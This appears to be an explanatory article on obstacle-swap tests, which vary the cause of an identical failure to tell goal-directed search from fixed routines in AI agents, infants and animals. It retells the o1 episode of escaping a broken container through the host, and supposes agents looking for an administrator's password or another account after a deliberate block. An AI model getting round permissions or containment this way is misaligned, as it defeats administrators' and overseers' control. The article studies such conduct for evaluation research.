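# Obstacle-swap tests: giving an agent the same failure with different causes

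## What it means to change the cause of a failure and keep its appearance

An obstacle-swap test examines how an agent copes with failure. The experimenter stops the agent in the same visible way several times, for example with the same error message, but varies the cause to see whether the agent also changes how it tries to get past the obstacle. Most of the agents tested are language models that operate software, though psychologists have run similar tests on infants and animals.

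Suppose such an agent has finished a budget report and tries to save it to a shared drive, but the save fails with only the message "permission denied". If the agent's login session has expired, it should log in again and retry. If it mistyped the path and tried to save to a colleague's folder, it should correct the path. If an administrator closed the folder on purpose, for example during an audit, the agent should stop and report that it could not save the file.

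A response that suits one cause can fail or do harm under another. Logging in again does not fix a wrong path. Stopping when a session has expired leaves the job unfinished when two more calls would have completed it. Picking a different path after an administrator has closed the folder is worse, because it may well succeed and put the report somewhere the administrator never meant it to be. Repeating the same call fails in all three cases, so counting retries alone would not show whether the agent could tell the causes apart.

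### How a failure reaches an agent

An agent of this kind is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop and reading their results. In the loop that Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) describe in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, the model writes a tool call, which is structured text containing a tool's name and arguments. A client program runs the call and appends the result to the conversation. The model then receives the whole conversation again, from the user's request to the latest result, and writes its next call or a final answer. When a tool fails, the failure only adds more text to the conversation, which the model reads before choosing its next action.

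In the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, a tool error is sent as an ordinary successful reply with an error flag. The protocol's developer documentation, *Errors*, advises programmers to put any recovery hint in the text of the reply, because "it is the only thing the model has to work with".

That is a slight overstatement, because the agent also has the rest of the conversation and can call another tool. In the budget example, the conversation may already show the cause, since the agent's own failed call contains the mistyped folder name. But the agent gets the error message without having to look for it, and if that message is the same whatever went wrong, the agent has to find the cause in the conversation or through another tool call.

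A *block* is an event that stops the agent's current way of reaching its goal, such as the failed save. The *symptom* is what the agent then sees, such as the two-word message. A *remedy* is what the agent does about the block: retry, correct the call, use another tool, ask for help, or stop and report. The *cause* is the state of the world that produced the block and determines which remedies will work or are permitted. A *probe* is an action the agent takes to learn the cause, such as reading a log or checking whether the session is still active.

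Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, built a benchmark called ImpasseBench that includes a case similar to the budget example. An agent must fix a bug in a program, but the source code folder belongs to the machine's superuser and is read-only, so the agent's edit fails. Looking up who owns the files is a probe, and the result establishes that someone with higher privileges has to step in. The benchmark also accepts that conclusion if the agent runs chmod, the command that changes file permissions, and the system refuses. But running chmod is also an attempted remedy. Actions commonly serve both purposes. A retry, for example, is both an attempt to get past a failure and a check on whether the failure was temporary, so an observer cannot always tell probes from remedies by the action alone.

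Retrying can be an expensive way to check why a call timed out. Woo and colleagues point out that a timeout does not by itself establish that an operation failed. Suppose an agent orders a spare part and the call times out. The timeout looks the same whether the order never arrived or it arrived and only the confirmation was lost. Retrying fixes the first problem, but in the second case it buys the part twice. Checking the list of open orders would have shown which had happened, at no risk.

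The wording of an error can be a poor guide to the right remedy. For example, researchers have designed experiments in which permission errors require opposite responses. Woo and colleagues class a permission denial as something the agent cannot fix, so the correct action is to stop calling tools and tell the user. In Xu and Wu's (2026) *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, a service rejects one particular tool until the agent logs in again, so the correct action is to log in and repeat the call. Each response is right in its own experiment, so an agent that always stops on a permission error, or always logs in, would do perfectly by one standard and fail by the other.

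### Two accounts of a successful recovery

Suppose the agent in the budget example logs in again and the save goes through. The agent may have used *goal-sensitive search*, working out which action would get the report saved, given the likely cause. Or it may have a *fixed repertoire*, a set of learned responses to surface cues that it uses regardless of the cause, in which case it logged in again because it saw the words "permission denied".

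A fixed repertoire can be large and sophisticated. Language models learn from a great deal of text about troubleshooting, and developers then train many of them further on whether they complete tasks. A model could easily learn a routine of logging in again, then trying a different folder, then looking for an account with more rights. If the session has expired, the first step works and the model seems insightful. If the path was mistyped, the model takes a little longer to succeed and seems determined. The routine looks bad only when an administrator has closed the folder, because the model then goes on to look for someone else's account.

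One successful recovery is weak evidence of whether an agent is searching for a way to reach its goal or running through a fixed repertoire. The swap helps separate the two by keeping the symptom and changing the cause. A fixed repertoire should produce the same responses in the same order, while goal-sensitive search should produce different ones, such as a login for the dead session and a report to the user for the closed folder. This prediction holds only if the agent can get some evidence of the cause. If nothing it can discover differs between the cases, even the best searcher can do no better than bet on the most likely cause every time, and an observer couldn't distinguish that from a habit.

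Psychologists have long made a similar distinction between goal-directed and habitual action. In the standard version, given in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026), an individual takes a goal-directed action for the outcome it should bring, while a cue triggers a habitual action whatever the outcome is now worth. The classic test is outcome devaluation, in which the experimenter trains an action that earns something, makes that thing worthless, and checks whether the action stops. An obstacle swap keeps the outcome, here the saved report, as valuable as before and changes which action will produce it. The paper also warns that behaviour in a devaluation test does little by itself to narrow down what is going on inside, because a simple task has many possible solutions, and this applies equally to swaps.

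An agent's persistence does not show which account is right. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) considered measuring goal-directedness by how many times a model measures a toy block before committing to an estimate of its height. But they note that language models can get stuck repeating the same output, so a high count may reflect either diligence or a loop. The same ambiguity applies to an agent that keeps trying to open a locked folder.

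The LessWrong post *models may behave differently in graded episodes* draws much the same contrast for habits that come from training, between "reward-instilled reflexes" and "flexible reward-pursuit". A model with a reflex repeats the same surface behaviour, while a model engaged in flexible pursuit changes its behaviour with circumstances to keep reaching some further result. The post classifies a number of well-known misbehaviours of current models as reflexes.

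Both accounts can also be true of the same agent. In the dialogue *Context-dependent consequentialism*, Matt MacDermott distinguishes a system that works towards one fixed goal in every context from one that can work capably towards goals but takes them, if it has any, from the context. MacDermott adds that there need not be "a single dial of consequentialism", since a system can choose actions for their consequences more in some matters than in others. An agent might search carefully when a file goes missing but fall back on a stock retry when a server is busy. A swap that uses permission errors is therefore evidence about how the agent handles permission errors, and a broader claim requires swaps that use other kinds of failure too.

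### The reverse test

The swap can also be reversed, so that the failures look different but share a cause. In the expired-session example, the file tool might return "permission denied", the calendar tool a login page, and the search tool an empty list. Logging in again fixes all three. An agent that traces the failures to the session should do so each time, once it has had a chance to check. An agent with a fixed repertoire is likely to respond to each symptom instead, by asking for access to the folder, trying to read the login page as calendar data, and telling the user that the search found nothing.

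Neither test is enough alone. An agent that responds to every error by logging in again will pass the reverse test on the expired session, so it takes a swap to expose it. An agent could also pass a swap by picking up on an accidental cue, such as a slightly longer delay before the message when the session has expired. That agent will probably fail the reverse test, where the symptom changes.

Xu and Wu's experiment includes both tests. They make tool calls fail for several different reasons but show the agent the same uninformative notice, "Operation failed.", which is a swap. They also return to the same saved failure and vary the text the agent reads about it, which changes the symptom and keeps the cause. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark in which agents trace faults in data pipelines, also varies the symptoms of the same fault, but for a different purpose. If the fault is a renamed column,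 the ordinary error message names the column, and an agent can copy the answer without investigating. The benchmark therefore includes a "blind" condition that withholds the detailed logs and gives only a general category of symptom, so the agent has to look for the fault.

### Why the distinction matters

Some arguments about AI risk rely on stories of agents getting around obstacles. A much-cited one comes from OpenAI's 2024 *o1 System Card*. In a hacking exercise, OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program and retrieve a secret string, the "flag". The program was supposed to run in a container, a sealed-off environment on a larger machine, but the container failed to start. The model found a way to control the containers on the host machine, then tried to diagnose the broken one and failed to fix it. It then started a new copy with a command that printed the flag. OpenAI judged the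 behaviour benign and normal for system administration, but also saw in it "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals call for the same means, such as more resources or more access. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares retell the story in their 2025 book and conclude that o1 "behaved as if it wanted to succeed". The blog post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies review part 2* quotes and disputes that line.

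That may be right, but experienced administrators also routinely list the containers, inspect the broken one and restart it with a different command, and plenty of written guides describe these steps. A stock response to a dead container could produce every step of the episode up to the last command, and perhaps that one too. The episode included only one cause of the error, so nobody can tell from it what the model would have done if the organisers had caused the same error by withdrawing the exercise.

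The two accounts lead to different expectations about what an agent will do. If it runs on a fixed repertoire, an unfamiliar obstacle should stop it, and the danger is that it will use a familiar response in the wrong place, such as applying a routine workaround to a deliberate refusal. If it searches for a way to reach its goal, it may also get past obstacles that no one trained it on, including those meant to contain it. The underlying idea is that a goal-directed system would act differently if its actions had different effects. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases a formal definition of agency on this idea.

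An agent that searches for ways to reach its goal can still misbehave. It might log in again when its session has expired, but look for the administrator's password when the administrator has closed the folder. Its remedy changed with the cause, and the new remedy could well get the file saved. That is evidence of search, but it is also what the administrator was trying to prevent. An experiment that scores remedies only as "correct" or "incorrect" can conflate whether a remedy tracks the cause with whether the agent had permission to use it.

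### The same design under other names

Few researchers use the phrase "obstacle swap", and the relevant experiments are spread across several fields. Researchers who test tool use usually distinguish *transient* failures, which clear when the agent repeats the call, from *permanent* ones, which do not. Comparing the two is an obstacle swap if the agent sees the same error in both cases. Researchers who work on medical cases use the term "counterfactual diagnosis" for keeping the patient's complaint, changing the illness behind it, and checking whether the answer changes to match. Engineers who study server outages call the task root-cause analysis, and *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026) describes agents that must choose between "one failure type versus another with the same symptoms". *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), on testing language models for particular applications, presents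 the same logic in a table that links a symptom to its candidate causes, the evidence that separates them, and the resulting action.

*Skill2Env* (AllSpark Team, 2026) gives the most explicit instructions for building such tasks, in a list of 100 ways to make a practice task harder for an agent. In "cause discrimination", several causes produce the same symptom and the task provides probes that tell them apart. "Persistence diagnosis" requires the agent to distinguish a passing interruption from a lasting defect, and "probe scheduling" offers several probes that use different amounts of resources. This is close to an ideal test design, but the team used its tasks to train a model. An agent that has practised on many such tasks may have learned "run the probe, then branch on the result" as a routine, so its results on a test that resembles its training will be hard to interpret.

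Other designs use the same terms but test something different. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) compares tools that report an error with tools that return a plausible wrong value. That comparison varies how visible the failure is, so it mainly tests whether the agent notices a problem. ImpasseBench is closer to an obstacle swap because it mixes blocks that clear on a retry with blocks that need outside help. Chen and colleagues point out that an agent that asks for help at the first error fails on the first kind, while one that never asks fails on the second. But a read-only disk and a full disk produce different error messages, so an agent with a good enough list of messages and responses could do well without working out the cause. The closest pair to a true swap is probably the two sandbox faults, where the agent's working environment either fails twice and then recovers or is gone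 for good.

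## When such a test can tell search from a fixed routine

An agent follows a *policy*, a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and gives the probability of each possible next action. The cause of a failure can therefore affect what the agent does only by changing something the agent sees.

Suppose a call to a file server times out, either because the server is overloaded or because the agent has the wrong address. Suppose also that anything the agent could try would look the same in both cases. When the timeout arrives, the agent has the same history either way, so its policy gives the same odds for its next action. The result of that action also looks the same, so the odds for the following action are the same too, and so on to the end of the run. Under these conditions no agent, however capable, can treat the two causes differently. If an experimenter still records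 a difference, either it arose by chance or the agent had some clue to the cause.

A language model picks each word at random from the likely options, so two identical copies can act differently on the same input. For this reason, *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* relies on comparing repeated runs rather than single replies. The same paper points out that, in compensation, an experimenter can copy a trained model exactly. In an obstacle swap, the experimenter can save a run at the moment of the timeout and continue it many times under each cause from an identical past, which is impossible with a child or a crow.

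### Where the cause can show

A swap works only if the cause leaves a trace that the agent can find. The trace can appear before the block, in the result of a probe, or in the result of the first remedy.

If the clue to the cause comes before the block, the agent's first response to the failure can already differ between the causes. For example, the agent may have read an email ten steps earlier announcing that the server had moved to a new address. The test then measures whether the agent connects an old fact with a new failure. But the two conversations now contain different text, and the agent may be reacting to the text alone. A model that has just read about addresses may be more likely to change an address whatever goes wrong next. An experimenter can check for this by following the same email with an unrelated failure, such as a full disk, to see whether the agent still changes addresses.

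A probe avoids that problem because the two histories stay identical until the agent looks. If the server has a status page, the experimenter can record separately whether the agent opens the page and whether it acts on what it finds. Agents can fail at either step, and researchers have found agents that collect the deciding evidence and then don't use it. Showing every agent the status page tests the second step alone.

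The trace of the cause is least useful when it appears only in the result of the first remedy. The agent has to choose that remedy without evidence, so only its later actions can depend on the cause, and those will differ even for a crude script. The script "retry, and if that fails, correct the address" stops after one step when the server was briefly busy and goes on to a second step when the address was wrong. Its record therefore varies with the cause, although the script contains nothing about causes.

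### A timeout with two causes

Suppose 60% of timeouts on this server come from overload and 40% from a wrong address. Waiting and retrying works 90% of the time under overload and never when the address is wrong. Correcting the address works 95% of the time when the address is wrong and never under overload.

An agent that can try only one remedy and has no evidence of the cause should retry, which succeeds in 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of cases, against 0.4 × 0.95 = 38% for correcting the address. With a perfect probe, the agent can match the remedy to the cause and succeed in 54% + 38% = 92% of cases. But the crude script also reaches 92%, because its retry clears 90% of the overloads and its second step then fixes 95% of the wrong addresses.

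| Strategy | Overall success | First remedy under overload | First remedy with a wrong address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry once | 54% | Retry | Retry |
| Correct the address once | 38% | Correct the address | Correct the address |
| Probe, then use the matching remedy | 92% | Retry | Correct the address |
| Retry, then correct the address | 92% | Retry | Retry |

The first remedy tried distinguishes the last two strategies, but final success does not. The probing agent starts with a different remedy for each cause, while the script always starts with a retry.

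Following the script can be a sensible strategy. Without a probe, a perfect reasoner would do the same. It would first try the remedy more likely to work. If the retry failed, the chance of a wrong address would rise from 40% to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.06), or 87%, so it would then correct the address. Even with a probe, the script may be the better plan. It needs its second step in only 46% of cases, so it uses 1.46 calls on average, whereas probing and then acting always takes two. If all calls count equally and a failed retry does no harm, an agent whose only goal is to get the file has no reason to check the status page.

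So a swap can tell search from a fixed routine only if a wrong first remedy carries a penalty. The experimenter can limit the agent to one remedy, in which case the probe raises the success rate by 38 percentage points, or choose a task, such as placing an order, in which a needless retry does damage.

The probe must also be accurate enough to be worth following. Suppose the status page names the right cause with probability *q*, whichever cause is present. An agent that follows the page then succeeds in 0.92 × *q* of cases, which beats a blind retry only if *q* is above about 0.59. If the page is right 55% of the time, a sensible agent ignores it and always retries, as an agent with a fixed routine would.

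The two causes must also call for different remedies. If waiting fixed both, an agent that always waited would make the best choice every time, and nobody could tell whether it had searched for a remedy or followed a fixed routine. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) make a similar point in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* with a stone that craves cheese but cannot move. Nothing the stone could do would bring the cheese closer, so random behaviour is as good as the best behaviour. They conclude that behavioural definitions of goal-directedness are too permissive unless researchers qualify them.

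### Two scores

The *discrimination score* puts the difference in first remedies into a number. It is the rate of a given remedy under one cause minus its rate under the other:

D = P(remedy | cause 1) − P(remedy | cause 2)

For retrying, the agent with the perfect probe scores 1 − 0 = 1 and the script scores 1 − 1 = 0. An agent that follows a status page with 80% reliability scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and no agent that looks at that page once, and has no other evidence, can do better. In general, the score cannot exceed the largest difference that the causes make to the probability of any set of observations, which statisticians call the total variation distance. If the observations are identical, the maximum score is zero, which is the constraint from the start of this section. A score is hard to judge without knowing the maximum, since 0.6 may mean that an agent wasted good evidence or that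 it used all the evidence there was.

The *pair score* is stricter. The experimenter runs the same task once under each cause and counts the pair only if the agent chooses correctly both times. A script that always retries is right in every overload run and wrong in every run with a bad address, so it scores 50% on a balanced set of single runs. That may look like partial understanding, but the script scores 0% on pairs. An agent that flips a coin also scores 50% on single runs but 25% on pairs, so an experimenter should compare a pair score with 25% as well as with zero. The agent with the 80% status page is right in 80% of single runs and, if its two runs are independent, in 64% of pairs.

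An agent can have a perfect discrimination score for retrying and a pair score of zero. For example, it might retry when the server is overloaded and give up when the address is wrong. Its behaviour depends on the cause, but it lacks, or doesn't use, the remedy for a wrong address. Reporting only the pair score would hide the fact that it distinguished the two causes.

Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, use a pair score for a related problem. They give a language model identically worded evidence with two different questions. In one pair, the evidence is that two groups of schools had followed similar trends in sixth-grade mathematics before a programme began. This supports comparing the schools later on sixth-grade mathematics, but not on ninth-grade mathematics. Kong and Li trained a simple classifier to read the right answer from the internal states of three small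 models. It reached a balanced accuracy of about 65% on single questions but got both questions right in only 18 to 21 of the 49 pairs. When they removed either the evidence or everything around it for one of the models, the classifier got no pairs right. An obstacle-swap test can use the same control. If the experimenter hides the evidence that distinguishes the causes and the agent still tells them apart, it is getting information about the cause from somewhere else.

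### What counts as adapting

An obstacle swap fits with Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. They contrast such a system with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe but would not change size if the pipe were wider.

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three icy squares. The mouse chooses left or right, moves that way with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slips three times out of four, choosing left becomes the better option and gets the cheese with probability 0.7. A mouse that switches to left is adapting to the changed effect of its choice. Swapping the cause of a timeout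 makes the same kind of change, because a retry reaches the file under only one of the causes.

Kenton and colleagues also test why a system adapts. They make the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. A mouse that responded to the ice only to get the cheese should then stop responding to changes in the ice. The same step would strengthen an obstacle swap. The experimenter could tell the agent that the user already has the file, then vary the cause of the timeout. If the agent still matches remedies to causes, its behavior looks more like a troubleshooting routine than an attempt to get the file.

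The definition depends on the system knowing about the change. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes made before an agent settles on its policy, which it can take into account, from changes made afterwards without its knowledge. Their mouse could learn about new ice over many trials, but it can't adapt if the ice changes in a single trial without warning. A failure to adapt therefore counts against an agent only if evidence of the change reached it. But telling the agent "the address is wrong" almost tells it what to do, so a better test provides evidence the agent has to interpret, such as an address in the project's documentation that differs from the one in its failed call.

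Kenton and colleagues allow adaptation to come from redesign or retraining, but this changes what counts as the agent. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. Designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat. On this definition, the thermostat forms an agent only together with its design process. The same usually goes for a policy that stops learning after training. In a discussion of the paper on the Alignment Forum, their coauthor Tom Everitt says that a spinal reflex likewise inherits its agency from evolution, and suggests calling systems that are agentic in themselves "proper agents".

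An obstacle swap is meant to test the model itself, so the experimenter has to keep the model's weights (the numbers set by its training) the same under both causes and start every run in a new conversation. Otherwise, a difference in behavior may come from further training or from practice on earlier trials. A language model with fixed weights can still adapt within a run, because each new tool result changes the text it works from.

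In the same discussion, Ryan Carey raises the difficulty that an observer applying the definition to a physical system has to decide what counts as the system's policy. Carey doubts that there is an objectively right answer. Strictly speaking, a language model with fixed weights has one policy, which gives the odds of the next action for any history, and moving a server doesn't change that policy. The model responds differently to a timeout only because the status page is now part of the history. Observers may therefore disagree about whether the model is adapting to the world or applying the same rule to a new input.

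### Rules that pass the test

The second observer has a serious objection to obstacle swaps. An agent might have learned to open the status page after a timeout, then wait and retry if the page shows "overloaded", or look up the address if it shows "unknown host". This agent would get a perfect discrimination score and every pair right without considering what it wanted the file for. Its responses are as fixed as the crude script's, but they depend on a more specific cue than the timeout.

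Neuroscientists have encountered this problem in the *two-step task*, a popular test of whether people and animals plan. A player chooses A or B. Choice A usually leads to state *a* and choice B to state *b*, but 30% of the time each leads to the other state. Each state then offers a chance of a reward, and the chances drift over time. Suppose the player chooses A, lands in *b*, the less likely state, and wins. A planner switches to B, because B usually leads to *b*. A simple habit learner repeats A, because a reward followed it. Researchers have taken the planner's pattern as evidence of planning.

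In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) simulated several kinds of player. In the original task, the planner won on 55.7% of trials and the habit learner on 55.8%, so their win rates could not distinguish them. Simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found that planning did not improve accuracy in that task. Akam, Costa and Dayan then made the task more predictable, so that planning helped, and added a player that treats the place of the last reward as a cue. It learns four fixed responses, such as "after a reward in *b*, choose B" and "after no reward in *b*, choose A". This player never looks ahead, but its choices show the same pattern as the planner's in the standard analysis.

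An analysis over more trials distinguished this player from the planner, because its choices depended only on the previous trial while the planner's depended on several. Another simulated player estimated which state was currently giving more reward and used a fixed rule to turn that estimate into a choice. Its behaviour looked very similar to planning even in the longer analysis, and the researchers could tell the two apart only by fitting a detailed mathematical model of each to the data.

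One way to answer the objection is to change the facts the learned rules depend on. Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues (2021), in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, did this with 17 mice over about 230,000 trials, occasionally reversing which choice usually led where. A rule like "after a reward on the left, choose the top port" then stops being reliable, but a planner can learn the new connection and keep planning. The mice behaved very differently in this version than in one with fixed connections, which suggests that they use such shortcuts when a task allows it. Even in the changing version, the model that best fitted their choices mixed planning with habit.

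The equivalent for the timeout would be to change which remedy goes with which reading. The server's documentation might state that an overloaded server blocks anyone who retries, and that users should book a slot instead. An agent that works from the documentation will book a slot, while one that follows the old rule will retry and get blocked.

Another reply is to use causes that the agent cannot have met before. This matters especially for language models. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* treats extrapolation from training text as the most critical rival explanation when a model appears to share a human psychological process, and none of the 43 studies it audited had ruled this out. If the cause is invented, such as a made-up storage system with odd rules, the agent cannot recall the remedy and has to figure it out from a description of how the system works.

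Researchers studying animal minds have used unfamiliar materials for the same purpose. A dog that avoids stealing food in front of a person may understand that the person can see it, or may follow a rule about open eyes and body position. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a "goggles test" to tell these apart. The animal learns from its own experience that one of two similar objects is see-through and the other is not. It then watches someone try to look through one of them, and the person's eyes and posture don't show whether they can see.

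Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024), in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, ran versions of this test with 92 pet dogs. The dogs explored two tunnels, one with a transparent screen inside and one with an opaque screen. The first experiment checked whether the dogs remembered which was which, and 23 of the 32 dogs went first to the transparent screen when they had a reason to look through. But they were no more likely to follow the experimenter's gaze through the transparent screen than through the opaque one. In a second experiment, dogs showed no preference for stealing a treat where the opaque screen blocked the experimenter's view. The memory check makes this failure informative because it shows that the dogs knew which screen was transparent but did not apply that knowledge to what a person could see.

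Unfamiliar causes make it less likely that an agent is following a fixed rule, but they do not exclude it. A dog that passed might have learned that this tunnel blocks the view and then applied an old rule about people whose view is blocked. An agent facing an invented storage system might follow the general rule "read the documentation and do what it recommends". It is always possible to propose a broader rule that would explain the same behavior.

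In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that if an agent makes good choices after each of a very large set of changes to its environment, an observer could in almost all cases reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from those choices alone. The observer mixes the changes in varying proportions and notes where the agent's choice flips. In the timeout example, the observer could gradually make overload less common and tell the agent the new odds each time. An agent that gets only one remedy should switch from retrying to correcting the address when the share of overloads falls below 51%, because 0.9 × 0.514 is about equal to 0.95 × 0.486. The observer can use that switching point to work out how well the two remedies work relative to each other, and can work out the whole model from enough such points. A rulebook good enough to pass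 every test would therefore contain the same causal information that a searcher uses.

This narrows the gap between rules and search, but only for agents that have passed a huge number of tests, whereas a single swap compares just two causes. The proof also excludes tasks in which the agent's decision changes the part of the world that determines its success. A single choice of remedy can meet the proof's conditions if it amounts to a bet on the cause. A longer recovery usually doesn't, because one retry may lengthen the queue that the next one joins. *General agents contain world models* (2025) presents a similar result, in which an observer uses an agent's policy to work out how the environment behaves. Both proofs establish that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent consults a model when it chooses.

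### Searchers that fail, and a grid world

The test can also make a searching agent look like one that runs on habit. An agent may be searching for a way to reach the file but believe that "unknown host" means the server is busy. It will then retry under both causes and get a discrimination score of zero, although each choice made sense given that belief. Before concluding that an agent runs on habit, an experimenter should check what it knows, for example by asking it in a separate conversation what each status message means and what would fix the problem. The memory check with the dogs served the same purpose.

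Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for mistaken beliefs inside the model. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, text maps of small mazes and asked it to walk to a goal one step at a time. They also changed how the problem looked while keeping its structure, by making four altered copies of each of 300 mazes: a mirror image, a quarter turn, a version with rows and columns exchanged, and a version with the start and goal swapped. The shortest route stayed the same length in every copy, and the agent's performance did not change significantly on any measure.

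That result is evidence against crude habits such as "go right and then down", which mirroring the map would disrupt, but not against every fixed rule. The rule "step towards the goal unless there is a wall in the way" works just as well on a map that has been turned around. It would also do badly in mazes with many dead ends, which is consistent with the agent's results. The share of its moves that lay on a shortest route fell from 100% on open maps to 67% in the densest mazes. But a planner that loses track of long routes might show the same decline.

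Another part of the study comes closer to an obstacle swap. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, which was now useless, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs. The difference gives a discrimination score of 0.83, so the agent mostly responded to what the key was for. But useless keys still affected its route. Three quarters of its wrong moves on the maps without the door were towards the key, and when two routes were equally short, it collected a useless key lying on one of them in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. They also left the whole map visible, so the agent could see that the door was gone without probing. In trials with parts of the map hidden, even the stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking backtracked needlessly and headed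 for known dead ends, which made it hard to tell whether it lacked the ability to reach the goal or wasn't pursuing it.

To find out how the agent represented the maze, the researchers trained a classifier to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one, so many errors may have been sensible moves based on a faulty internal map. The evidence is suggestive at best, since the classifier identified only around 70% of the squares correctly and the real map usually predicted the agent's moves better than the reconstruction. The researchers also replaced the activity in one layer of the network at a time with activity from a maze where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. This never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts, though replacing all the layers at once always did. The researchers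 found a rough map inside the model but did not show that the model used it to choose its moves.

Even well-documented behaviour may thus not show whether an agent looks ahead or follows a very good set of rules. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a model as planning only if its internal activity represents a later word in advance and that representation influences the words leading up to it. By this standard, Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, improvised on a poetry task for which earlier work had found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku planned ahead, yet both models produced valid poems. Gemma also planned its answers to some programming tasks and improvised others, with no clear pattern.

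## Infants, apes and birds facing failures that look alike

Psychologists tested infants and animals with failures that had hidden causes long before anyone tested language models this way. Infants and animals can't explain what they think went wrong, so the experimenters had to infer it from what their subjects did next.

### A toy that stays silent

*16-month-olds rationally infer causes of failed actions* (Gweon and Schulz, 2011) came close to a full obstacle swap with 83 infants. Each infant watched an adult make a toy play music by pressing a button. The infant then pressed the button on that toy or a similar one, and nothing happened.

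The toy could plausibly have stayed silent because the infant was pressing the button wrongly or because the toy didn't work. In the first case, somebody else should try the toy, and in the second, the infant should try another one. Both were possible, because a parent sat next to the infant and a red toy lay out of reach on the far end of a cloth that the infant could pull.

An earlier report on the first experiment, Gweon and Schulz's *Is it me or the world?* (2010), explains that the toy's button was a dummy. The real switch was underneath the toy and worked when someone pressed the toy down on a hard table. The infant's tray had a layer of felt, which was too soft to work the switch.

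In Experiment 1 the adult played music on a green toy. Half the infants then got the same green toy, and the other half got a yellow one they had never seen working. Infants with the green toy had just watched it work for the adult, so their own pressing was the more likely cause of the failure. Infants with the yellow toy pressed much as the adult had, but on a different toy, so the toy was the more likely cause. With the green toy, 64.3% of infants turned to the parent first and the rest went for the red toy. With the yellow toy, only 21.4% turned to the parent first, which gives a discrimination score of 0.43 for asking a parent.

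Gweon and Schulz considered two other explanations for this result. Infants with the green toy already had the one that could make music, so they may have had less reason to want another. They might also have handed it to a parent because they thought it was broken and wanted it fixed. In that case they were blaming the toy, whereas the experimenters had taken the same action as a sign that the infants blamed themselves.

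Experiment 2 dealt with both problems by giving every infant the green toy and varying only what the infant had seen beforehand. Each infant watched four presses, two of which produced music.

| What the infant saw | Likelier cause of the infant's failure | Turned to the parent first |
|---|---|---|
| One adult succeeded twice and failed twice | The toy | 31.6% |
| Two adults each succeeded once and failed once | The toy | 29.4% |
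| One adult succeeded twice, another failed twice | The person | 68.4% |

The infants all held the same toy, so wanting the musical one can't explain the difference. If they had been asking the parent to fix the toy, they should have turned to the parent most often when the toy was unreliable, but that was when they did so least. The second group also rules out the simpler explanation that infants who have just watched two people handle a toy are more willing to pass it to a third person.

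Experiment 2 changed the evidence about the cause of the failure but kept the toy the same. This still works as a swap, but the infants saw the evidence before the failure, so they may have followed a rule such as "if a toy works for some people and not for others, give it to someone else". Babies have plenty of chances to learn that rule, since many of their things work better when a parent uses them.

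The three groups of infants pressed the button about equally often, which fits less well with the idea that they reasoned well about causes. Pressing again makes more sense when a toy works half the time than when it works only for other people.

The groups were also small, with fewer than 20 infants each. Every infant saw only one kind of evidence, so nobody can calculate a pair score. A group difference of just under 0.4 could mean that all the infants were slightly more likely to choose the right remedy, or that some matched the remedy to the cause every time and the others ignored the cause.

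No other laboratory seems to have published a direct replication. The closest follow-up is Bridgers, Altman and Gweon's *How can I help?* (2017). In that study, 52 children aged two and three first explored three identical-looking toys, each with a yellow button on one side and a red button on the other. The yellow button played music on two of the toys and did nothing on the third. The red buttons never did anything. An adult who had not seen this then came in, picked a toy, pressed the button on top, got no music and asked the child for help.

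The top button was yellow for half the children, so the adult must have picked the broken toy. It was red for the other half, so she was pressing the wrong button. The children could go to her toy or to the other two, which lay on a tray. When she had the broken toy, 73% went to the tray, compared with 27% when she had pressed the wrong button.

The discrimination score of 0.46 slightly understates what the children worked out. The seven who went to the tray after a wrong press turned a toy over to reach the yellow button, so they had also noticed the adult's mistake. However, the two failures looked slightly different, because one involved a yellow button and the other a red one. A child could do well just by remembering that yellow buttons usually play music and red ones never do, though there was little else to know about these toys.

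### People who won't help and people who can't

A person can also be the obstacle. In *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'* (Call, Hare and colleagues, 2004), an experimenter fed chimpanzees through a hole in a clear panel. On some trials the chimpanzee got no food, either because the experimenter refused to give it or because he tried and failed.

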